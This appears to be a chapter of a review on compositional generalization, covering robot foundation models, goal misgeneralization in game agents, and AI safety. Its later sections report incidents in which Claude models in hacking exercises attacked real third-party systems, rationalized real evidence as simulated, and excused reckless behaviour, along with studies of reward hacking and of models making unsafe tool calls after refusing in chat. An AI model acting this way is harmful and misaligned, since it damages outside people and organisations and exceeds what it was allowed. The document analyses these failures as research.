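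The researchers also tried a "stair" pattern, keeping each change in place while making the next. This produces more varied combinations for about the same effort. Policies trained on the stair data and BridgeData succeeded in 31 of 40 trials in two new kitchens, compared with 24 for the one-at-a-time data and 1 for the basic set-up. But when the researchers combined varied data for putting a fork in the container with unvaried data for taking it out, the robot couldn't take the fork out under the conditions that had varied only in the first task.

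In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) developed this approach by checking which parts of an instruction a policy tends to ignore. They told simulated robots to grasp a blue cup when the only objects were a blue star and a red cup. A robot that reached for the star was following the colour and ignoring the type of object. Across six pretrained models, colour generally had the strongest influence, while size and the verb had the weakest. Collecting more varied data on the neglected factors usually worked better than the other strategies they tried. Ignoring the verb can be unsafe, since a robot that pushes a full cup instead of lifting it could spill it.

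These strategies save work only if the chosen factors can be recombined. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance, gives two examples from lighting. In the first, the factors were a shadow's left-right position and its front-back position. A policy trained with shadows in two places could also handle the two places that combined the left-right position of one with the front-back position of the other.

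The second example varied a lamp's position and the direction it pointed. In training, the lamp was either on the right pointing left or on the left pointing right, so it always lit the object. Recombination failed for a lamp on the left pointing left, which does not light the object. Both values are familiar, but they interact because the effect of the lamp's direction depends on its position.

A different list of factors would have made the problem easier to spot. If the second factor were whether the lamp points towards or away from the object, "away" would clearly be a new part, because the lamp always pointed towards the object in training. Xiao and colleagues recommend checking that factors recombine before using them to plan data collection. This check requires testing at least some of the combinations that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

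## A household robot using an air fryer it was never taught to use

The robot arms in the previous section trained on a known list of tasks, so researchers could say exactly which combinations were new. Companies that build general-purpose robots train them on far more varied data and usually have no such list. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, introduced a vision-language-action model called π0.7. It could load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the company had collected no demonstrations of that task. The paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents this as compositional generalization. How accurate that description is depends on what the training data contained and how much help the robot had.

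### What the prompt contains

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. Most of them belong to a pretrained vision-language model, and a smaller network turns its output into movements. The company's earlier models received only a short description of the task, such as "peel vegetables". The prompt for π0.7 can also include:

- the current step, such as "pick up the peeler"
- goal images, which show what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later or at the end of the step
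- labels for speed, for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and for whether the robot is making a mistake
- the type of motor command to use.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the observations and the prompt:

maximise log π(actions | observations, prompt)

Suppose half of the shirt-folding data is neat and half is clumsy. If the prompt only says "fold the shirt", the model learns to imitate a mixture of the two. If the prompt also labels each example with a quality score, the model can learn which movements go with which score, and the user can then ask for a score of 5. Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their laundry data, with and without the labels. As the amount of data grew and its average quality fell, performance kept improving with the labels but could get worse without them.

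Ai and colleagues argue that the extra detail also helps the model recombine skills. This may be because "open the fridge door" is a step in many different tasks, while "clean the kitchen" describes one long sequence. *AC-VLA* (2026), a paper on similar models, attributes failures on new combinations mainly to learned links between whole task descriptions and particular movements. Labelling the steps separately should weaken those links.

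The goal images add knowledge from outside the robot data. A separate image generator, pretrained on images and videos from the web, draws a new goal image whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. It may be able to draw a sweet potato in an air fryer even if no robot has ever put one there.

### The sweet potato trial

The trial had three stages:

1. The researchers gave the robot only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement, the robot made some false starts and completed part of the task but did not finish it. In the paper, Ai and colleagues are blunter, writing that simply asking for a long unseen task like this "would not work".
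2. A person coached the robot through the task with spoken instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". It did much better, and better still with generated goal images.
3. After several coaching sessions, the researchers trained a second model, called a high-level policy, to give the next instruction itself. It used the camera images, the task and the earlier instructions. With this model in the coach's place, the robot did about as well as it had with a live coach.

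The robot scored one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. It did not have to set the temperature or remove hot food. In a related test, it emptied an air fryer that contained eight fake fries.

The often-repeated rise in success from 5% to 95% comes from an interview with Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, which appears in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can…*. The figures do not appear in the text of the paper. Shi was describing an early air fryer experiment, in which the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task to the model. The article doesn't say how many trials there were. The team also settled on the wording after seeing the robot fail, so 95% may overstate how well the robot would do on a task nobody had prepared for.

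The figure is better evidence of how much success can depend on wording. A tester who has found the right phrase could see 95% success while a user at home who asks for the same thing in other words sees 5%. A test of such a robot therefore has to vary the wording, among other things.

### What the robot had already seen

The researchers searched the training data for air fryers and found two of the company's own episodes, recorded in a home. According to the labels, the robot pushed the frying basket into the fryer in one and put the basket at the far left of the counter in the other. The researchers also found data from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the DROID video shows a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside.

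| Scored step | Closest known training episode |
|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | a different arm opens one (DROID) |
| Pick up the sweet potato | none named |
| Put it in the air fryer | the same arm puts a bottle in one (DROID) |
| Close the air fryer | a robot closes one in a home |

Physical Intelligence describes these episodes as "quite different" from what its robot did. But The Decoder considers the bottle episode very close to the test and compares it to data contamination in language models, where a model has already seen test material during training.

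The table supports the milder reading of "never taught". Air fryers were already in the training data, and the DROID arm had performed two of the four steps in one episode. But the object, the robot and the full sequence were different in the trial. Some of the fine-tuned robots in the previous section failed after much smaller changes, such as being asked to put a blue cube on a green plate. A cleaner test would be to delete the air fryer episodes, retrain the model and repeat the trial.

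Even that would depend on finding all the relevant episodes. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks are unseen, because related skills may appear in the data under another label or as an incidental part of another task. A search for "air fryer" would miss an episode that includes one but is labelled "put the leftovers away". They did exclude any data their models produced during generalization tests, which prevents one obvious kind of leak.

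They add that the distinction matters little in practice, since a user can prompt the robot to do the task either way. That is reasonable when judging the robot's usefulness, but the distinction matters for safety. They report that success rates often exceed 90% on seen tasks and are between 60% and 80% on unseen ones, so a user who doesn't know which kind of task they are requesting can't tell whether to expect the robot to fail one time in ten or four times in ten. Shi says in the BusinessGhana article that it is very hard to know where the model's knowledge comes from "or where it will succeed or fail".

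The same uncertainty affects other companies' results. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li Yuan, 2026) describes a robot model from the company Generalist. Researchers taught a robot to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, which it used in the same way. When they gave it a dustpan instead, it pushed the blocks onto the dustpan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had taught it to use either object in this task, but it may have used a dustpan in another. Generalist had already gathered more than 500,000 hours of data before the previous version of the model, far too much for anyone to watch. The new version can also attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, which Generalist likens to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do.

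### Who supplied the steps

A robot told only what task to do has to divide it into familiar steps and carry out each one in an unfamiliar setting. When a coach chooses the steps, puts them in order and decides when to move on, success is evidence only that the robot can carry out the steps. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, makes the same distinction in the BusinessGhana article, saying that you can't just tell the robot to make toast, but that talking it through the toaster tends to work pretty well.

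The autonomous version still relies on the coach's work, because the high-level policy learned from coaching on the same task, so the task was no longer unseen. It is a real advance that a person can teach the robot a new sequence by talking, without operating it by remote control. But the result doesn't show that the robot could work out the sequence for a different appliance.

A coach also supplies judgement about safety. In one home episode, the robot put the basket at the far left of the counter. This is sensible if the basket is cold, but a basket at 200°C could melt a plastic chopping board. The right spot depends on the basket's temperature, which ordinary cameras can't see. A coach who knew that the fryer had just been running would choose another spot. If every coaching session used a cold fryer, the high-level policy would have no data on how temperature affects where the basket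 should go, however well it had learned the steps.

General-purpose language models may eventually take over some of the coach's work. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra control of a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The painting was very good after five iterations. The training data for a model like this probably included the fact that air fryer baskets get hot, but the model would have to apply that knowledge on its first attempt.

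### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

The shirt-folding test is stronger evidence than the air fryer example, because the company knew which robots it had used to collect folding data. Most of that data came from a pair of light arms. The researchers then tested π0.7 on two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, and for which they had no laundry-folding data. With generated goal images, the robot folded the shirt in 80% of trials.

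For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts with the UR5e by remote control. The operators had an average of 375 hours of experience across the company's robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. They made three attempts each, without practice, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. (One of these figures must be slightly off, because 24 successes in 30 attempts would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%.) With so few attempts, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The robot roughly matched the operators' first attempts, though they would presumably have improved with practice.

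This task contains an interaction, because the right way to grasp a shirt depends on the arm. Operators of the light arms often tilt the gripper to press the fabric against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the shirt from directly above, which suits the heavier arm better. It could not have produced this grasp by replaying the folding data. It may have combined what it learned about shirts with what it learned about the UR5e from other tasks, such as stacking plastic containers. That would be useful recombination, although the goal images also helped.

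### Reversed habits and less varied data

In two further tests, the researchers asked the robot to go against its training. In the data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the researchers asked for the opposite. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though they had only collected data for moving it from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did significantly better than the company's earlier models on both tasks, but it needed goal images for the second.

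The fridge result is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the six points were for opening and closing the two doors, which the robot also did in training. Following unusual instructions has a drawback too, because if a robot will throw plates in the bin when asked, its habits can't be relied on to stop it from carrying out a careless or malicious request.

Another experiment tested whether varied data helped with unseen tasks. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the 20% of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. The first did much worse on short unseen tasks, which agrees with the controlled studies of coverage in the previous section. But this doesn't prove that the model recombined skills, because the most diverse data is also the most likely to contain something very similar to the test tasks.

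### Familiar objects, familiar places, wrong pairing

Vision-language-action models have often failed badly on pairings that researchers know are missing from the data. Yang and colleagues, who taught robots to match coloured cubes and plates, also tested four publicly released models in a simulated kitchen. After fine-tuning on six pairings of an object and a destination, the models succeeded in 89–97% of trials on those pairings. The table gives their success rates on five new pairings of the same objects and destinations.

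| New pairing | π0 | π0.5 | π0-FAST | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle on plate | 6% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine bottle on stove | 2% | 77% | 1% | 0% |
| Cream cheese on cabinet | 0% | 79% | 7% | 7% |
| Cream cheese on plate | 4% | 25% | 88% | 1% |
| Cream cheese on stove | 3% | 22% | 1% | 3% |

Putting the cream cheese on the stove was hard for all four models, but their success on the other pairings varied widely. π0-FAST did well at putting it on the plate and poorly at putting it on the cabinet, while π0.5 did the opposite. A tester could not have predicted these differences from a list of the parts or from another model's scores.

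In about 84% of its failures, π0.5 did a familiar task instead of the one requested. For example, when asked to put the wine bottle on the stove, it sometimes put it on the wine rack, as in training. A monitor that checks for fumbling or dropped objects would miss these failures, because the robot moves competently throughout. When the researchers gave π0.5 an empty instruction, it turned on the stove in one trial.

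Zhang and colleagues, who built the guidance system described in the previous section, changed one factor at a time in another set of simulated tasks. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 94% on the original tasks to 41% in a different scene, 40.5% with a different destination and 25% with a different familiar object. It succeeded 49.5% of the time with an object it had never seen. New parts are therefore not always harder than new combinations, and four of the five general-purpose models tested did better with the unseen object than with any of the recombinations. This is probably because a robot can often handle a new object by repeating its old movement, whereas a new pairing requires it to go somewhere else.

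Developers can train on the missing combinations. *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (2026) does this with synthetic demonstrations. *SkillVLA* (2026) instead changes the model's design for two-armed robots, using a separate expert network for each arm so that any known left-arm skill can be combined with any known right-arm skill. This suits jobs in which each arm works alone, but two arms carrying a pot of soup have to respond to each other.

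π0.7 may do better than these models because its data is broader, its prompts are more detailed, or its tests were closer to its training. The published results don't separate these explanations. The failing models had also been through fine-tuning on narrow sets of demonstrations, while π0.7 had no extra training for its test tasks. That difference matters for customers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service through which other companies can upload their own data and fine-tune its latest models. A customer whose demonstrations always pair the same objects with the same places could end up with a robot that ignores part of the instruction, even if the original model followed it. The customer would have to test the missing pairings again after fine-tuning.

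## A game agent that kept its skills and pursued the wrong goal

A robot like π0.7 can throw dishes in the bin on request because the prompt specifies its goal. Many game-playing agents get no instructions, so they must learn their goals from rewards in training. In a game called CoinRun, an agent learned the wrong goal even though every reward was correct.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like.

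Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The coin, platforms, enemies and end wall were familiar, and only their arrangement was new. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

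"Goal" here describes behaviour. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

### How often the agent missed the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A crude policy that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.5%, because many coins lie on the route, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had partly learned to collect coins. Armstrong and colleagues think its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the end wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

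When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent scored almost the same as before. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that completely ignored it would, so the coin may have had some influence.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues instead solved the problem by spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level. Their agent could then find coins anywhere.

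In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse had to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner during training, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. They also tried training with the cheese in increasingly large regions around the corner, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Variation that is enough in one game may therefore be too little in another.

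### What the training levels left undetermined

Any spot in a level may have a coin, an end wall, both or neither. The table compares two goals the agent could have learned, with a reward of 10 for reaching the right spot.

| Coin here | End wall here | Reward if the goal is the coin | Reward if the goal is the wall | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 10 | 10 | yes |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | yes |
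| yes | no | 10 | 0 | never |
| no | yes | 0 | 10 | never |

The training levels have single-value coverage, since they include spots with and without a coin and spots with and without a wall. But they contain only the combinations in the first two rows, where the two goals give identical rewards. A level with the coin in the middle contains the combinations in the other two rows, both of which are new.

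Suppose the agent values a spot according to a simple sum:

value = a × (1 if there is a coin) + b × (1 if there is a wall)

The first row gives a + b = 10, and the second holds for any a and b. The designer intended a = 10 and b = 0, but a = 0 and b = 10 would fit the training data equally well, as would a = 5 and b = 5. More levels of the same kind would not rule out these alternatives. A level with the coin away from the wall would show that a = 10, and therefore that b = 0. Without the assumption that the values add, we would need a separate example for the last row.

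*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training situation, training may produce a fully capable agent that pursues the wrong one. Which goal it learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and training method, their tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour features that are simpler for the network to use or that bring it reward more often.

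Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

The agent also had a critic, a second component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The two components had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels.

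A designer who listed the parts of this game would probably include the coin and the wall but might not think of a direction as a part. The world claim from the first section holds, because the rule "collect the coin" is the same wherever the coin is. The learning claim is only half true, because the agent learned to jump and dodge in ways it could recombine in new levels but did not learn which object mattered.

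### Keys and chests

In another maze game from the same paper, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest brings a reward. The most that the agent can earn is therefore

number of chests opened = min(keys collected, chests reached)

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key let the agent open one more chest and collecting all the keys was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

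This is an interaction, because the value of a key depends on how many chests are left. It also differs from CoinRun because collecting keys is a necessary step towards the goal. Many real tasks have such steps, and a policy that learns to value one for its own sake will look fine while there are few chances to take it.

### Why competence makes the failure worse

Shah and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and kept incurring penalties. It did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though its input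 included the penalties it was receiving.

Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Incompetence can sometimes be just as harmful, since a car that can't steer may also kill someone. But an incompetent agent's failures are usually easier to notice, and it is less able to get around obstacles, including any that people put in its way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin as an example of how an AI model can become misaligned with its developers' intentions.

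### Whether the data specified the goal

One objection is that the agent made no mistake. The researchers cared about the coin, but nothing in the agent's training distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", and going right earned the full reward.

Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They say the failure is unavoidable with such ambiguous data unless the agent's inductive biases happen to match what the designer wants. Shah and colleagues call the feedback in these cases "underspecified" rather than incorrect.

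Deployed systems face the same ambiguity, usually without anyone planning it. Shah and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and a pneumonia detector that gave more positive results for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) produced the effect deliberately in a language model. The correct answer to every multiple-choice question in its biased training data was option A, and the model learned to choose that position. Every training set holds constant some features that will later change, and developers can't vary a feature they haven't thought of.

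The objection also doesn't apply to another game from Shah and colleagues, in which an agent earned rewards for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training had rewarded apples and never shields, so the data did contain the information it needed. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem.

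### Remedies

If only a few training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, ordinary training may give those levels too little weight. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner succeeds in at least 99% of them, so learning to look for the cheese can raise its success rate by at most one percentage point.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a way to give the rare levels more weight. For each level, they define

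regret = best achievable reward − reward the policy actually gets

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. For the mouse that runs to the corner, regret is zero in the 990 ordinary mazes and high in most of the other 10, so the adversary keeps selecting those high-regret mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Regret is also zero in an impossible maze, because no policy could do better there, so the adversary won't favour it. The researchers prove that a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case regret can't have this failure on any mix of the levels available to the adversary.

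In experiments with ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of three games until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals, and in the third until about 1% did. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels distinguished the goals. The most advanced method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 did, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible reward for each level.

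Outside simple games, developers usually have to estimate that best reward. The researchers used the highest reward the agent had ever achieved on the level. With this estimate, the advanced method did worse than ordinary training in their version of keys and chests. If the agent has never done well on a level, the estimate stays low, so the adversary can treat the level as already mastered.

All of these methods also require finding or creating levels that distinguish the goals, and giving correct rewards in those levels. Language model developers have a similar difficulty. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that changing the data worked mainly when the unwanted behaviour came from specific examples. In CoinRun, the wrong goal can't be traced to particular training levels, because the coin is beside the wall in all of them.

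Unlabelled examples from the new situation can help a model learn the right rule. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a model learned to score answers to questions asking which of five foods was the odd one out. When every training question contained four fruits and one other food, "choose the one that isn't a fruit" was always right. A model trained this way often did no better than chance on questions with four foods of another kind. A model also trained on unlabelled questions from the new category learned the correct rule.

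Armstrong and colleagues had applied a similar idea to CoinRun in 2023, using their company's proprietary algorithm. From 50 unlabelled test levels, the algorithm produced two candidate goals. A person could then pick the right one by comparing two images. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. Both methods need data from the new situation before the system has to act safely in it.

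Another approach is to predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of other objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted, for about 90% of pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. A simple model fitted only to agents trained in one stage could also predict the preferences of agents trained in two.

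This could eventually help developers of language models, which also go through several stages of training. But the study used only small mazes and one type of network, and its findings may not apply even to similar games. In the study, shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

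An agent could also ask for help when it is unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever its probabilities for the next move showed high uncertainty. The agent always did better with this help. But it rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin, and most often asked at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin.

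## Language-model agents that took real systems for a simulation

The CoinRun agent had to work out its goal from rewards. In a series of 2026 incidents, Claude models had a clearly stated goal, but their instructions were wrong about the environment they were working in. Anthropic, which develops Claude, analysed four of these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

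All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a standard test of hacking ability. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, called the flag. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but didn't list which systems it was allowed to attack. A mistake in the test environment, which an outside company had built, left the models connected to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In each run, one model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

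- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model broke into an unrelated organisation's system.
- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its target. It then came across a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.
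- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine.

### How the models explained the signs away

Mythos 5 saw many signs that the internet was real. It wrote that a registration page's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that uploading the software to the real repository would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security companies' scanners later installed the software, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

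To check whether the model could recognise these signs, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised that the evidence was real in only 1% of its steps. The researchers also paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers soon after it had committed to the upload, but almost never by the time it published the software, more than a thousand steps later.

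The research model was more careful and spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It found genuine security certificates, but some replies seemed implausibly fast, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays.

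Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because it could reach the website and the name matched. When researchers asked who had given permission, and whether that covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that it had no permission.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the incidents also showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, which favours evidence for carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, though it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

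### Was it a new combination?

The incidents can be read as a new combination of two familiar parts, a test briefing and real machines, though Anthropic doesn't describe them this way.

| Briefing | Machines | Right response | Familiar from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hacking exercise | simulated | attack the target | yes |
| ordinary work | real | don't attack | yes |
| hacking exercise | real, owner has not agreed | don't attack | probably not |

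A model that attacks any machine it can reach during an exercise does as well in the first row as one that checks who owns the machine. The two behave differently only in the third row. An exercise makes an attack acceptable only if the machines are part of the exercise, so whether to attack depends on both the briefing and the machines.

The parts seem to have been familiar. Mythos 5 could recognise a real system and stated the rule against attacking one, but it failed to put the two together, like the language models that could recall two facts but not combine them. It is harder to establish whether the combination was new. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope, but this covers only its tests, and the training data may still have included such an exercise.

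Anthropic's replays also show that recognising the situation did not always change the model's behaviour. Researchers edited the record just before a harmful step, let the model continue, and repeated this many times.

| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | signs that the internet was real | wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but left the exercise about as often as before (45%) |
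| Mythos 5 | a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | never continued with the original upload, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing that the company had existed for years | used the company's system in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | a notice from the company's system forbidding access | used it in 23%, almost always only to read |
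| Opus 4.7 | a note in the instructions forbidding access | never used it |

A second explanation is that the briefing was false. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. A human tester might also have trusted the instructions at first. But a false briefing doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real.

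Another case involved no misconfiguration, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that the software site GitHub was "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have decided that the developers it was deceiving there were part of the test. The limits in these tests were also loose. AISI told Axios, in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that it hadn't instructed the models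 to avoid the internet.

Reckless pursuit of the task fits the replays better. Mythos 5 often carried on after writing that the target might be real. When researchers reminded it to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier. The research model gave up every time when its instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty, so it seems to have kept attacking partly because it had no accepted way to stop.

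Training may have encouraged this persistence, but the evidence is mixed. Many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. Some of these episodes involved faulty tasks with no proper solution. But the behaviour became rarer as training went on, which would be surprising if training consistently rewarded it. Anthropic trained one version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking (earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the task), and this led it to attack a simulated outside company in 38% of runs. None of the released models Anthropic tested did so.

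These explanations are compatible. The unfamiliar combination helps explain why earlier tests gave so little warning, and recklessness helps explain why the models continued when the signs became clear. Later models do better but still fail. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how often they would do the same on the real internet.

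### Refusing in chat, acting with tools

Developers have long taught models safe behaviour mainly through conversation. A model learns to say no to a harmful request, and developers hope it will also refuse to act on one when it has tools, such as a function that sends money.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: ordinary chat, chat with tools available, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as making a trade without the required approval. Their main measure is

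divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / all harmful requests refused in chat

If a model refuses 100 harmful requests in chat but makes unsafe calls in response to 20 of them when it has tools, its divergence is 20%. The table gives the results without the added pressure.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
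| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high, so a chat test would have missed the difference. Command R's low divergence is less reassuring because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

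The wording may account for part of the gap, because only the tool versions named specific tools. The models are also small by current standards. Safety reminders in the instructions cut Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

Gupta and colleagues also found that in four of the five models, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) likewise found that adding an agent's role and tool descriptions to a request made models less safe and weakened their internal signs of refusal.

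The gap also appears when models control machines. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that frontier models that refuse a request in chat don't always refuse it when controlling a robot. The study used only one wording per task and few trials, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

Refusal learned in plain text does sometimes carry over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers trained models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls, and tested them on 296 harmful behaviours absent from the training data. Harmful tool use fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo 12B and 54.8 in Hermes 3, but only 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. This was a pilot with one training run per model, and the method did not transfer cleanly to every model they tried.

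### Teaching reasons as well as examples

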